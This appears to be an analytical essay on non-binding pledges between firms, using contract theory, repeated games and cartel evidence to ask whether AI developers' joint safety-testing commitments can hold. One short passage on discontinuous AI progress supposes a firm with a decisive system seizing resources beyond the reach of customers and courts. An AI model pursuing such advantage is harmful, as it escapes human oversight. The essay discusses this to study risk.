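# Non-binding statements of values and commitments between firms, and their use among AI developers

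## What a non-binding statement between firms is and why it might be kept

Companies sometimes sign a joint declaration of values or commitments that none of them expects a court to enforce. Six makers of mobile robots did so in October 2022, in an open letter to their industry. The signatories were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and China's Unitree Robotics. They promised not to weaponize their general-purpose robots or the software behind them, and not to support anyone else in doing so. According to the text in Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022), they also promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible" and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk. They said they did not object to the technologies that governments already used for defence and law enforcement. The letter contains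 no complaints procedure, penalty or review date.

An inter-firm statement is a written declaration that several firms make jointly and do not intend a court to enforce. It differs from three things that resemble it.

One is an enforceable contract. In *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, Macaulay (1963) treated a contract as a combination of careful planning for what might happen and a legal sanction for non-performance. Either can exist without much of the other. The robot makers did a little planning, since they thought about customers as well as themselves, but they did not provide for a legal sanction.

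A single firm can rewrite its own code of ethics at any time. For instance, only the tractor maker John Deere decides what is in its code of conduct for suppliers. By contrast, none of the six robot makers can amend the 2022 letter on its own, though each can stop honouring it.

A non-binding statement between firms is most similar to a set of similar promises that firms make separately. The robot makers invited such promises when they called on everyone else in robotics to make pledges like theirs. Suppose twenty companies had responded with twenty texts, some ruling out guns and others ruling out any device that can injure. A robot carrying a tear-gas launcher would then break only some of the promises, and an outsider would have to read each company's text to find out which. The companies also wouldn't have promised anything to each other.

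### The argument in five premises

A firm that gains by breaking a non-binding promise needs some reason to keep it. One argument is that informal sanctions provide this reason. These are penalties that people impose without using the law, such as criticism, lost business, lost staff and exclusion from joint work. The argument has five premises, each corresponding to a step in designing or judging a statement.

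1. Firms deal with one another, and with the same customers, employees and officials, again and again. A breach today can therefore cost them something tomorrow. The test is to check that each firm gains by keeping its word.
2. Those other parties are able to impose informal sanctions. Testing this means asking who would punish a breach, and whether they would learn of it in time.
3. The sanctions deter only if the punishers act together. This too depends on who the punishers are, and on what punishing costs them.
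4. To act together, they need a shared judgement on whether a given act is a breach. Such a judgement is a classification, and the test is whether different readers of the text reach the same one.
5. A public text supplies that shared judgement. Whether it does depends on the wording, and in particular on the choice between broad principles and specific rules.

If all five conditions hold, a firm can still suffer for breaking a commitment that has no legal force. The third and fourth need some explanation. A customer who drops a large supplier over a broken promise usually ends up worse off and barely reduces the supplier's revenue. The supplier will notice if a hundred customers leave in the same month, but each of them has to expect that the others will also see a broken promise, rather than a misunderstanding or a hard commercial choice. Gillian Hadfield and Iva Bozovic drew on interviews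 with businesses to develop this point about classifying conduct.

A building dispute in Wales suggests how a non-binding text might be used to judge conduct. Birse Construction and the developer St David signed a "Cardiff Bay Charter" for a block of luxury flats, promising trust, openness and mutual support. They later went to court over whether they had ever concluded a formal building contract. The trade magazine Building reported the judge's view that the charter, though not legally binding, set the standards by which to measure the parties' conduct. That view is close to the fifth premise, but Estates Gazette notes that it was a side remark. The charter's aims also seem unlikely to settle an ordinary dispute between a builder and a developer, since the partners undertook to build at "least cost", work towards "zero defects" and maximise profit for everybody.

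The judge also thought the charter explained why the two companies had neglected their paperwork, because people who have agreed to trust each other are unlikely to be strict about formalities. That neglect had legal consequences. The appeal judges sent the case back, and according to Contract Journal's *Charter or contract?* (2000), the eventual conclusion was that the parties had formed no contract.

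### How businesses use and ignore contracts

The classic evidence that firms keep promises without courts comes from Macaulay, a law teacher at the University of Wisconsin, who interviewed 68 business people and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. All but two of the companies had plants in Wisconsin and 17 made machinery, and Macaulay warned that the sampling bias might be considerable.

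The buyers and sellers Macaulay interviewed shared a view of cancelled orders that differed from the law's. In law, a buyer who orders a thousand parts and then refuses them owes the seller its expenses so far plus the profit it expected. Yet all ten purchasing agents he asked expected to cancel freely, paying at most for major expenses such as scrapped steel. All 17 sales people he asked said they often had to accept this. One lawyer had learned not to call a cancellation a breach, because clients objected that they had done nothing wrong.

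Lawsuits were rare. Only five of 12 purchasing agents and two of ten sales managers had ever been in a contract dispute where both sides brought lawyers, and none had been through a trial. Many did not care whether their agreements were enforceable. Seven interviewees worked for firms that regularly promised to supply whatever quantity a customer turned out to need, a type of deal that was probably unenforceable in Wisconsin. Three of them were company lawyers who knew this, but none of the seven thought it mattered. A packaging manufacturer audited its own orders and found that it had failed to agree terms, or to form a contract at all, in 75 per cent of them in 1953 and 59.5 per cent in 1956.

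Macaulay explained this partly by sanctions that need no court. A dissatisfied buyer could withhold payment or place the next order elsewhere. Some buyers sent graded report cards to their suppliers' top managers. Salesmen and purchasing agents had often known each other for five to 25 years, and people gossiped about firms' failures at trade association meetings and country clubs. People did sue when the relationship was already over. Cases involving dealers whose franchises had been cancelled by a manufacturer were among the most common contract cases to reach the appeal courts, and these dealers had no future business left to protect.

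Macaulay's findings are good support for the premises about repeated dealing and informal sanctions, at least among mid-century manufacturers, but weaker support for the rest of the argument. Much of the punishment he described needed no joint action, since an injured customer could do real harm alone by not ordering again. Rival firms that sell nothing to each other cannot punish each other this way, so they depend far more on third parties. Macaulay's interviewees also made little use of the written text. When something went wrong, they telephoned and negotiated, often as if no agreement existed. They could do this because trade custom filled the gaps and most of their products could be tested against a specification, which is not possible for promises about "responsible" conduct.

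Half a century later the written document looks more important. Bernstein's *Beyond Relational Contracts* studies the master supply agreements between large manufacturers in the American Midwest, such as John Deere and Harley-Davidson, and their parts suppliers. It draws on the agreements, hundreds of pages of interviews by the sociologist Josh Whitford and collaborators, and further interviews with lawyers and managers. The agreements are long and detailed, but the parties mostly do not design them to create legal obligations. One supplier called the contract "a formalized handshake". Harley-Davidson describes its agreement as a commitment about how the company will operate in the long term, not as a long-term commitment. In most small and medium-sized deals, the parties leave out the quantity, so nothing is enforceable until the buyer sends a purchase order and the supplier accepts it.

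The threat of a lawsuit has little effect in these relationships because, as Bernstein explains, a suit usually ends the dealings between the two firms. A buyer will therefore sue only if what it can recover, after legal fees, the cost of switching and the damage to its reputation, exceeds what it would gain by staying with this supplier instead of moving to the next best one. A single order is worth little compared with a relationship of many years, so suing is seldom worthwhile, and suppliers know it. Even buyers who want to end the relationship prefer to do so quietly because, as one manufacturer's lawyer put it, their world is very small and word gets around.

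The agreements instead allow other kinds of control. Buyers can withhold payment for a late or faulty delivery and impose a small fine, which hurts a supplier with little spare cash but doesn't end the relationship. Many can stop buying a part that is no longer competitive if the supplier fails to match the market, typically after giving the supplier 90 days to produce a plan. Deere's 88-page quality manual specifies points at which Deere's own staff must approve the work before production continues. The engine maker Cummins assigns one of its engineers to oversee production at each supplier's plant.

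An earlier draft of Bernstein's *Private Ordering, Social Capital, and Network Governance in Procurement Contracts* drew a direct contrast with Macaulay. The relationships between these manufacturers and their suppliers rely on the contract's written terms and on a costly apparatus for administering them, rather than developing informally around a contract that nobody consults.

This gives some support to the argument about inter-firm statements, because sophisticated firms evidently do pay for texts that they don't plan to enforce in court. But a Midwestern buyer has protections that the signatories of a joint declaration usually lack. It can inspect the plant, measure the part, withhold payment and stop doing business with the supplier, and it still relies on the law to protect its intellectual property and tooling. Bernstein's evidence is about texts used alongside these protections, so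 it doesn't show how much a text would achieve alone.

### Two problems a promise has to solve

One of the lawyers in Macaulay's study was tired of clients who said they could trust "old Max". The lawyer said the problem was reaching an agreement that both sides understood, not honesty. *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities* (Gibbons and Henderson, 2012) builds the same distinction between honesty and shared understanding into a general account of relational contracts, which are informal agreements that each party keeps because the future of the relationship is worth more to it than the gain from breaking the agreement. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses the term for agreements that a private actor or a group enforces through social sanctions or by cutting off valuable relationships. This definition allows for enforcement by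 outsiders, which a statement between rivals has to rely on.

The credibility problem is whether a party has reason to believe the other will keep its promise. The clarity problem is whether the two understand the promise in the same way. Gibbons and Henderson think a firm could in principle acquire credibility at once, whereas clarity may take years. Their examples come from inside companies. The welding manufacturer Lincoln Electric pays bonuses that managers and workers have to regard as fair, and no manual can define a fair bonus for a particular worker in a particular year. Besides knowing their own tasks, the parties need a shared understanding of what would count as breaking the promise, what anyone could do in response, and what losses each of those actions would bring.

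Each problem makes the other worse. When a partner does something unexpected, the other firm may be unable to tell whether it misunderstood the promise or is exploiting a loophole. A partner exploiting a loophole also has an incentive to claim that it misunderstood.

Commitments are hard to make credible because the parties' interests conflict. Gibbons and Henderson illustrate this with a game from the economist David Kreps. The first player can walk away, which leaves both with 0, or trust the second player. The second can then honour the trust, which gives both 1, or betray it, which gives the second 2 and the first −1. If they play only once, the second player does best by betraying. The first expects this and walks away, so both get 0 when they could have had 1. A promise beforehand doesn't help, because the second player would make it whether or not they intended to keep it. Repeating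 the game can change the outcome if the future gains lost by betraying are worth more than the extra point gained. The agreement is then self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it, given what it expects the other to do.

Problems that only require coordination are much easier to solve. When a phone call drops, it does not matter which person calls back, as long as they do not both call or both wait. Neither gains by misleading the other, so it is enough to agree in advance who will call.

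The five premises rely on this difference. Firms that make a promise face a conflict of interest, which a declaration does not remove. The premises assume that the people who might punish those firms face only a coordination problem, which a text can help with. They would all be willing to act if they knew that the others saw a breach too. So the statement works indirectly. It helps the punishers coordinate, and the reaction the firm expects from them changes what a breach is worth to it. The weak point is the assumption that they are willing to punish. A customer who likes a cheap product also has a conflict of interest, which the wording of a statement will not remove.

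### The objection that talk is cheap

Sceptics point out that signing is easy, both for a firm that intends to keep its promise and for one that only wants good publicity, so a signature doesn't show which kind of firm it is. The Verge's *Robot makers including Boston Dynamics pledge not to weaponize their creations* (2022) took this sceptical view of the robotics letter from the start. The signatories could still sell robots for surveillance and reconnaissance alongside soldiers or police, and Ghost Robotics, a competitor whose machines had already carried guns, had not signed.

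Later events strengthened the sceptics' case. Chinese state television showed a modified Unitree robot dog firing a mounted rifle, and the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar, Crawford Lead Letter Asking Pentagon to List DeepSeek, Gotion* (2025) places such a robot in a joint exercise of the Chinese and Cambodian armies in 2024. Unitree replied that it designs its products for civilian use and does no business with parties tied to the military, according to The Wire China's *While Politicians Fret, Unitree Is Selling Robots Across America*. If that is true, someone else obtained the robot and armed it. Unitree would then have broken its promise only if it had supported them or had failed to review a customer when a review was possible, and the letter does not contain enough information to establish either.

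There is also little sign that anybody punished Unitree for breaking its word. According to Reuters' *How U.S. military funding propelled China's robot dogs*, the Pentagon put the company on a list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, and in July the US communications regulator banned imports of future foreign-made models. The reported reasons were Unitree's contribution to China's defence industry and the protection of Americans from foreign threats, both of which would apply to a company that had never signed anything. Meanwhile, Unitree sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025, and by August 2026 it was worth about $9 billion.

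As the sceptic says, a signature reveals little about intentions. But the argument from classification depends on a text that many people read in the same way, and on people who care enough to act on it. Both seem to have been missing in Unitree's case. The failure of one weakly worded letter does not show that a better one would fail, but it does put the burden of proof on those who expect a statement to work.

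A company that develops artificial intelligence may want to be more careful than it dares to be alone. Suppose a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, spends three extra months testing a new model. If its rivals do not wait, it may lose customers and staff to them, and the public is exposed to their less-tested models anyway. If they all wait, none falls behind and everyone faces a smaller risk of a serious accident. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield have analysed this as a problem of cooperation between developers, and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the heads of six companies and the US president signed in September 2026, is a recent attempt to put shared promises in writing. How much such a text can do depends on what the companies prefer. A developer that likes shared caution best of all mainly needs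 assurance that the others will be cautious too. One that would rather race ahead while its rivals wait is in the position of the second player in Kreps's game, and others can rely on its promise only as far as the penalty for breaking it deters it.

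## Checking that each firm gains by keeping its word

Two firms that sign a pledge each face the same choice as the second player in Kreps's game. Unlike in that game, either firm can betray the other, and a breach may stay secret for some time before anyone reacts.

### A worked example

Suppose two AI developers have promised each other to spend three extra months testing every new model. We can divide the future into periods, each long enough for one round of releases. If both keep the promise in a period, each earns 3. If one skips the tests while its rival still does them, the one that skips reaches the market first and earns 5. If both skip them, neither gets ahead and both sell riskier products, so each earns 1. These payoffs are in arbitrary units and can include anything a company values, not only profit.

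Later earnings count for less than present ones. Suppose each firm values a payoff one period away at 0.95 of the same payoff today, and there is a 0.8 chance that the rivalry will still exist in the next period, since a company may fail, merge or leave the market. Multiplying these two numbers gives a discount factor, d, of 0.76. Keeping the promise forever is then worth 3 + 3d + 3d^2 + ... = 3/(1 − d), or 12.5.

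Now suppose that one firm starts to breach, that its rival finds out after k periods, and that the rival then abandons the promise for good. The breacher earns 5 in each of the first k periods and 1 in every later period. In today's terms this is worth (5 − 4d^k)/(1 − d). Keeping the promise is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5 − 4d^k, which rearranges to

d^k ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator, 2, is what a firm that breaches gains in each period until its rival finds out (5 − 3). The denominator, 4, is how far its earnings fall once the rival stops cooperating (5 − 1). The same calculation works for other payoffs, with 3, 5 and 1 replaced by what a firm earns when both keep their word, when it alone breaches, and when both breach.

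| Periods before discovery (k) | d^k | Value of breaching | Value of keeping | One-off loss needed to deter a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 8.2 | 12.5 | none |
| 2 | 0.58 | 11.2 | 12.5 | none |
| 3 | 0.44 | 13.5 | 12.5 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 15.3 | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 16.6 | 12.5 | 16.2 |

The pledge holds when the discovery lag is two periods but fails when it is three. The last column shows how large an informal sanction would make it hold. The sanction is a one-off loss to the breacher on discovery, perhaps because customers leave or researchers resign. At a lag of three periods, a loss of about 2.3 is enough, which is less than a firm earns in one period of keeping its word. At four periods, the loss has to be about 8.3. That may not be credible, because the remaining rivalry is worth only about 4.2 to the breacher after discovery. A firm facing a loss larger than that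 would do better to leave the market, unless the loss also affected its other business. Discovering a breach one period sooner can therefore support a pledge more than a much larger sanction can.

The example also assumes that the rival never resumes cooperating after a breach. If it eventually does, the punishment must last at least five periods to deter a breach that stays hidden for two. The punisher also earns 1 instead of 3 during those periods, so both firms would be better off resuming cooperation early, and a firm considering a breach may count on that. This kind of retaliation is also objectionable when the pledge is about safety testing, because the rival retaliates by testing less and the public bears part of the harm. Penalties from customers or employees don't involve less testing.

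### Where the condition comes from

In general, a party to a self-enforcing agreement stops if and only if its gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing, according to the economist Lester Telser's *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980). No outsider decides whether a violation has occurred or what damages are due. A 1987 chapter with the same title adds that the injured party's only recourse is to end the agreement once it has discovered the violation, which is why the condition includes the lag, k.

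Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what stops a seller from passing off low-quality goods as high-quality ones when buyers cannot tell the difference beforehand. They assumed that customers share information at no cost, so that a firm that cheats one of them loses them all. Even this does not guarantee honesty, because in a perfectly competitive market the price only just covers the cost of making the high-quality product, so an honest seller loses nothing when buyers leave. Honesty is more profitable than cheating only if the price includes a premium, and if the stream of future premiums is worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. The premium has to be larger if news of cheating travels slowly, or if new customers who have not heard it keep arriving. Klein and Leffler found the idea of such a premium in Adam Smith,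 who thought goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workers because customers trusted them with precious metals.

This result shows that publicity alone may not be enough to enforce a statement. If the two developers earned 1 from keeping their promise, the same as they would earn after it collapsed, the promise would not last, however patient they were and however quickly everyone heard of a breach.

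*Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, a later paper by George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy (2001), examines how ownership changes the temptation to break a promise. In the paper, a buyer promises its supplier a bonus for good work. If the buyer owns the equipment, and therefore the product, it can refuse the bonus and still use the product. If the supplier owns them, the buyer has to pay at least what other buyers would pay for the product. A drawback of supplier ownership is that it tempts the supplier to work on the product's value to those other buyers.

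Baker and colleagues also found that a tolerable fallback can make a better arrangement impossible, because a party that breaks its word loses less. In the example, if joint breach earned each developer 2 instead of 1, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.67, and a two-period lag would be too long. A law requiring some minimum of testing could therefore weaken a voluntary pledge to do more. But the law could also limit how much a breacher saves. If it cut what a developer earns by breaching alone from 5 to 4, the threshold would return to 0.5.

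The same three economists then studied alliances between companies in *Relational Contracts in Strategic Alliances* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2002). Such alliances give the parties many opportunities to renege, and in one case the economists list seven separate conditions for the agreement to hold. They show that all seven reduce to one: the largest temptation to renege must be smaller than the present value of what the relationship adds to the best available alternative. This simplification depends on the parties being able to pay each other.

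Competitors that sign a public declaration don't normally pay each other, and competition law may forbid it. Without such payments, each signatory has to pass the test separately, and a gain for the group as a whole isn't enough. Suppose that one developer is behind and could earn 6 by breaching, while the leader could earn only 4. With a two-period lag, the leader has ample reason to keep its word, but the laggard does not, since (6 − 3)/(6 − 1) is 0.6 and d^2 is only 0.58. If the leader paid the laggard 0.5 in every period until a breach came to light, both would keep the promise.

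### Temptations that change

A pledge that passes the test at signing may fail it later. In the example with a two-period lag, the gain from breaching alone only has to rise from 5 to 5.8 for a firm to no longer gain by keeping its word. Gibbons and Henderson work through several versions of this problem. If the gain from breaching rises permanently, firms that are not patient enough will cooperate until it does and then stop. If it fluctuates, they may cooperate fully when it is low and only partially when it is high.

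They cite evidence that resembles these predictions. A study of 161 countries between 1960 and 2006 counted 98 nationalizations of foreign-owned oil assets, which were more likely when the oil price was high and political institutions were weak. Research on price-fixing found that profit margins shrank in booms, when undercutting a rival is most profitable. Suppliers in Vietnam gave customers longer to pay if those customers had few similar suppliers nearby. Dal Bó also tested the continuation term directly in the laboratory by varying the chance that a repeated game would go on for another round, and people cooperated more when that chance was higher.

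None of this evidence concerns safety promises, and Gibbons and Henderson offer it only as illustration. But it suggests that those who draft a statement should calculate a signatory's temptation to break it both in an ordinary month and when it will be strongest, such as just before a rival's big release.

### Why passing the test does not guarantee cooperation

So far the calculation has assumed that the rival keeps its word until it discovers a breach. If the rival will breach regardless, a firm does better to breach too. Suppose a developer earns 0 if it tests while its rival does not, and 1 if neither tests. Both firms breaching forever is then also self-enforcing, with the same payoffs and patience as before.

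Many outcomes are usually self-enforcing, a result game theorists call the folk theorem. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) describes this result for firms that fix prices. If the firms are patient enough, they can sustain any level of profit between zero and the most they could jointly earn. Similarly, two developers might be able to sustain three months of testing, or one month, or three months for their largest models only. Meeting the condition only makes an outcome possible. To reach it, both firms have to settle on the same outcome and expect the other to have done so. A written text can help with this coordination problem.

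Whether a firm gains by keeping its promise depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to do the same. Suppose the rival either keeps its promise until it discovers a breach or breaches from the start. If breaches come to light after two periods, the firm does better by keeping its promise only if it puts the chance of facing a promise-keeper at 58 per cent or more. If they come to light after one period, 19 per cent is enough. As well as deterring dishonest firms, quick discovery keeps honest ones from being exploited for long.

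### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, use a simple game of this type to analyse competition between AI companies. A company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and defects if it does not. Cooperating companies still compete on everything else.

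Let p be the probability that the other company cooperates. Cooperation is rational when its expected payoff exceeds that of defection. The expected payoff from cooperating is p times the payoff from joint cooperation plus (1 − p) times the payoff from cooperating alone. The expected payoff from defecting is p times the payoff from defecting alone plus (1 − p) times the payoff from joint defection. Askell and colleagues use this condition to derive five factors that make cooperation more likely. One is a belief and the other four are payoffs, and each has a counterpart in the worked example.

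| Factor | Counterpart in the example | A favourable change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Trust | Estimated chance that the rival is a promise-keeper | From below 58 per cent to above it | Keeping becomes the better choice at a two-period lag |
| Shared Upside | 3 when both keep the promise | 3 rises to 3.5 | The pledge survives a lag of three periods |
| Low Exposure | 0 for keeping it while the rival breaches | 0 rises to 0.5 | At a two-period lag, the trust needed falls to 40 per cent |
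| Low Advantage | 5 for breaching while the rival keeps it | 5 falls to 4 | The pledge survives a lag of four periods, though barely |
| Shared Downside | 1 when both breach | 1 falls to 0 | The pledge survives a lag of three periods |

If the two developers met only once, trust would give neither a reason to keep its promise. A developer that kept its promise would expect 3p, and one that broke it would expect 4p + 1, which is larger for any p. Trust begins to matter when the game repeats, because a trusted partner's future cooperation is then worth protecting. Askell and colleagues accept that real competition has many rounds and that repetition generally makes cooperation easier, so they expect their one-round illustration to be too pessimistic about cooperation.

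All these payoffs are expectations, so a false belief can do as much damage as a real conflict of interest. A company that underestimates the danger of its own models will also underestimate the Shared Downside. More cautious companies will notice its attitude, trust it less and fear being left behind. Correcting the mistake may help even if the facts stay the same, so Askell and colleagues recommend spreading accurate information about risks and about what other companies believe.

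A companion article, OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), illustrates the factors with other industries. Makers of USB connectors gain little by departing from the standard, because their products wouldn't fit most devices. Electronics firms that switched to lead-free solder had little to fear from competitors that didn't, because European rules kept non-compliant products off the market. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants, because another failure could hurt them all.

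The first two examples are less encouraging than they look. In one, firms keep to the agreement because their products must be physically compatible, and in the other because a law enforces it. A developer that skips a month of safety tests still has a model that works with everyone's software, and a pledge alone cannot keep that model off the market. The nuclear example is closer to AI, but it took an accident to make clear to the firms what they all stood to lose.

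Askell and colleagues also point out that their game leaves out things that matter in practice. Companies can cooperate to different degrees. They may underinvest in safety without meaning to, because they fail to foresee the consequences. Others may be unable to tell whether a company is keeping an unclear agreement.

### If one developer could win outright

The result in this example depends heavily on the 0.8 chance that the rivalry continues. If that chance falls to 0.6, d falls to 0.57, and the firms gain by keeping the pledge only if a breach is discovered after a single period. At 0.5, they don't gain by keeping it even if a breach is discovered that soon.

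Some researchers have suggested that AI progress could be discontinuous, meaning that one new system might equal many years of earlier progress. Askell and colleagues suggest that a company with such a system might be able to undermine its competitors or seize resources, and that customers and courts would have little power over it. Fast progress without a sudden jump could have a similar effect, by making development more like a game played once.

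A decisive lead would weaken a pledge in two ways. It would shorten the rivalry, which lowers d for every firm. A firm might also cheat and gain the lead before anyone found out, which raises the payoff from breaching. A final round that every firm could foresee would be worse. No firm would have a reason to keep the promise in that round, so none would have anything to lose by breaking it in the round before, and the same would be true of every earlier round.

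This casts doubt on promises that firms would have to keep only near the end of a race. OpenAI stated in 2018 that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. If OpenAI had to act on this promise, there might be few later rounds in which rivals could punish it for refusing. It might still keep the promise out of conviction, or because its staff insisted, but it would have little reason to do so for the sake of future cooperation.

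Askell and colleagues, however, call the case for a definite end point speculative and note that AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead. Companies in such a race would still be tempted to cut corners, especially when the gap between them was small. A leader that was far ahead would have less reason to trade safety for speed. The companies would also keep dealing with each other, which could help sustain a pledge.

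The analysis covers only races in which moving first brings at least a moderate advantage, several companies compete and no leader is yet entrenched. The assumption about moving first is questionable, because companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some studies find that this often outweighs the benefit of being early. If that is true of AI, a firm gains much less by breaking its word than it does in the example.

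### What cartels show about lasting without courts

Cartels provide the largest body of evidence on agreements that rivals cannot enforce in court. A cartel is a group of firms that agree to raise prices or limit output. In many countries such agreements are illegal, so courts won't enforce them. Each member would like the others to keep to the agreement while it secretly sells more. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that secret price-cutting would generally undermine these agreements.

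Levenstein and Suslow reviewed a wide range of studies and found that cartels last about five years on average. Many collapse within a year, but many others survive for five to ten years, and a few last for decades. Cheating ends some cartels, but more often they end because new competitors enter the market or members cannot agree on how to adjust the deal when conditions change.

In theory, collusion is harder to sustain with more firms. If n equal firms share a monopoly profit, each gets 1/n of it in every period, whereas a firm that undercuts the others gets nearly all of it for one period and nothing afterwards. Colluding pays if d is at least 1 − 1/n. The value of 0.76 from the worked example is high enough for four firms but not for five. Six firms, the number that signed the Joint Commitment, would need 0.83. The threshold would be lower for a safety pledge, because a developer that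 skips its tests will not capture all its rivals' customers.

Levenstein and Suslow's *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010) examines what keeps cartels together, using 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. About a third had a scheme for compensating members whose sales differed from their agreed share, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up, which fits the point about side payments. Members close to bankruptcy were too impatient to go on colluding, as the condition predicts.

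The evidence on interest rates, which should also affect patience, is mixed. Among the 81 cartels, market rates made no difference to those that were otherwise stable. But *Price Fixing Hits Home*, which covers more than 500 cartels that the US Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, found that cartels broke up more often when real interest rates were high.

Cartels that punished suspected cheats were more likely to collapse, perhaps because the punishment did damage or because only cartels already in trouble resorted to it. Successful cartels focused on monitoring, for instance by having members report sales to one another or to a trade association.

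These figures come from a biased sample. Levenstein and Suslow warn that in some studies prosecutors in effect chose the cases, and nobody knows whether the cartels that escaped were similar. *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* reports that most estimates of the share of cartels uncovered by authorities fall between 10 and 33 per cent. The bias could run in either direction. Investigators have 20 years to find a cartel that lasts 20 years, while an attempt that fails in its second month may leave no trace, so the recorded average may be too long. But when the authorities break up a healthy cartel, its recorded life is shorter than it would otherwise have been. No one has a list of all the attempts, so the data cannot show how likely a new agreement is to succeed.

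Cartel members also collect the higher prices themselves, so each has a stream of profit to protect, of the kind that Klein and Leffler thought necessary. A safety pledge lacks this advantage, because much of the benefit of safer AI goes to people who are neither shareholders nor customers of the companies. The companies will weigh that benefit only as far as they care about it or someone penalizes them for ignoring it.

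An agreement can also last a long time without working. Levenstein and Suslow mention cartels that continued on paper for many years with little lasting effect on prices. A statement of values could easily survive in the same way, since a signatory gives up almost nothing by leaving the text in place.

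## Writing the text so that firms agree on what counts as a breach

The calculations so far assumed that both developers would recognise a breach. Suppose one of them tests a new model for three months, as it promised, then trains it a little further to fix a fault and releases it the same week. The developer thinks it has kept its word, but its rival thinks the three months should have started again. Customers who read about the dispute can't tell who is right, so most will probably do nothing.

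Most game-theoretic models of reputation leave out this problem by assuming that everybody agrees on which acts are cheating. In *What is Law?* (2011; final version 2012), Hadfield and Weingast built a model in which people disagree about this, to find out whether a community could have law without a central authority to enforce it. Statements between firms also lack such an authority.

### A seller and two buyers

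In the model, a seller deals with the same two buyers in every period, and both pay in advance. Occasionally the seller can cut its costs in a way that makes a delivery worthless to one of them. No court can penalise the seller, and the buyers can't set up a joint body to do so. Each buyer can only refuse to buy for one period. Neither buyer cares how the seller treats the other.

Suppose the price is 10, an honest delivery costs the seller 5, and profit in the next period counts for 0.8 of profit today. Cheating one buyer saves the seller 5. If only that buyer stays away in the next period, the seller loses a profit of 5, worth 4 today, so cheating pays. If both stay away it loses 8, and cheating doesn't pay. With price P, cost c and discount factor d, Hadfield and Weingast's condition for this situation rearranges to

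d(P − c) < c < 2d(P − c).

The buyers therefore have to act together, but each has its own view of what is wrongful. A factory that has just stopped keeping spare stock may find a two-day delay disastrous, while other customers would hardly notice. Nobody else can work out with reasonable effort how a particular buyer will judge a particular delivery. Having the buyer announce that the seller has cheated it doesn't help, because the seller can't avoid provoking announcements it can't predict.

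Hadfield and Weingast solve this by adding an institution that publicly classifies deliveries but cannot punish anyone. Their examples include village elders, a merchants' guild and the English common law. When a buyer complains, the institution announces whether the delivery was wrongful. If it was, both buyers boycott the seller for a period. The seller can predict most of these decisions and avoids acts that would lead to a boycott.

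A buyer needs a reason to join the boycott, because by then the harm is done, and often it was done to someone else. Suppose a good delivery is worth 15 to each buyer, and an undeterred seller would cheat each of them in one period out of five. Buying still yields 0.8 × 15 − 10 = 2 on average, so a buyer that skips a purchase gives up 2. Deterring every wrong would be worth 3 per period to that buyer. If the institution condemns only a share r of the acts the buyer considers wrongful, deterrence is worth 3r per period, or 12r in today's terms if it starts in the next period and lasts. A boycott that secures this deterrence is therefore worth joining if r is at least one sixth.

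One boycott can have such a large effect because neither buyer knows what the other thinks of the institution. A buyer that keeps buying instead of joining the boycott reveals that it no longer thinks the classifications are worth defending. The other buyer and the seller then expect no more joint boycotts, and the seller goes back to cheating. Each buyer therefore protects itself by punishing the seller for cheating the other.

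So a shared text doesn't have to match anyone's own idea of good conduct very closely. In this example, two customers with quite different values would both defend a text that condemned only a sixth of what each objected to. They would need a closer match if each doubted that the other would join in.

In this model, however, a boycott is an effective deterrent only if both buyers join it. If a developer has a million customers, nobody notices when one of them stays, and that customer has no reason to think its choice will affect the others. The argument is stronger when a developer has a few large customers or business partners. Hadfield and Weingast show only that such an arrangement can sustain itself once people expect it to work, not how a community would arrive at it.

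### What a classifying institution needs

Hadfield and Weingast work out which features the institution must have for buyers to keep taking part. Legal philosophers such as Lon Fuller had already proposed many of these features as characteristics of law, mostly because people can't follow the rules without them, whereas in the model people need the features in order to punish together.

| Feature | Meaning | Why joint punishment depends on it |
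|---|---|---|
| Generality | People can apply the classification to cases that nobody has listed | A buyer can judge whether it will have protection in situations that only it foresees |
| Stability | Today's classifications are a good guide to later ones | A boycott now brings protection that the buyer can count on |
| Prospectivity | The classification applies to future conduct | The seller can avoid wrongful acts before committing them |
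| Congruence | Decisions match the announced rules | Buyers and seller can predict decisions from the rules |
| Universality | The classification covers the concerns of everyone whose help is necessary | A buyer whose own complaints never count has no reason to join |
| Clarity and uniqueness | Each case has one answer, and one recognised body can settle it | Everyone knows when a boycott is due |
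| Neutrality | The answer doesn't depend on who works it out | Buyers don't have to guess at a judge's private interests |
| Public reasoning and open process | People can follow the reasoning and put their own case | Buyers with unusual needs can get them recognised |

Universality only requires the institution to serve the buyers whose boycott it needs. If two buyers are enough, it can ignore a third, and Hadfield and Weingast accept that their result would allow a system that protected an elite and ignored peasants. A statement between AI developers could have the same defect. If it depended on pressure from a few large corporate customers, it might address their concerns about reliability and confidential data very well but do little for members of the public who buy nothing.

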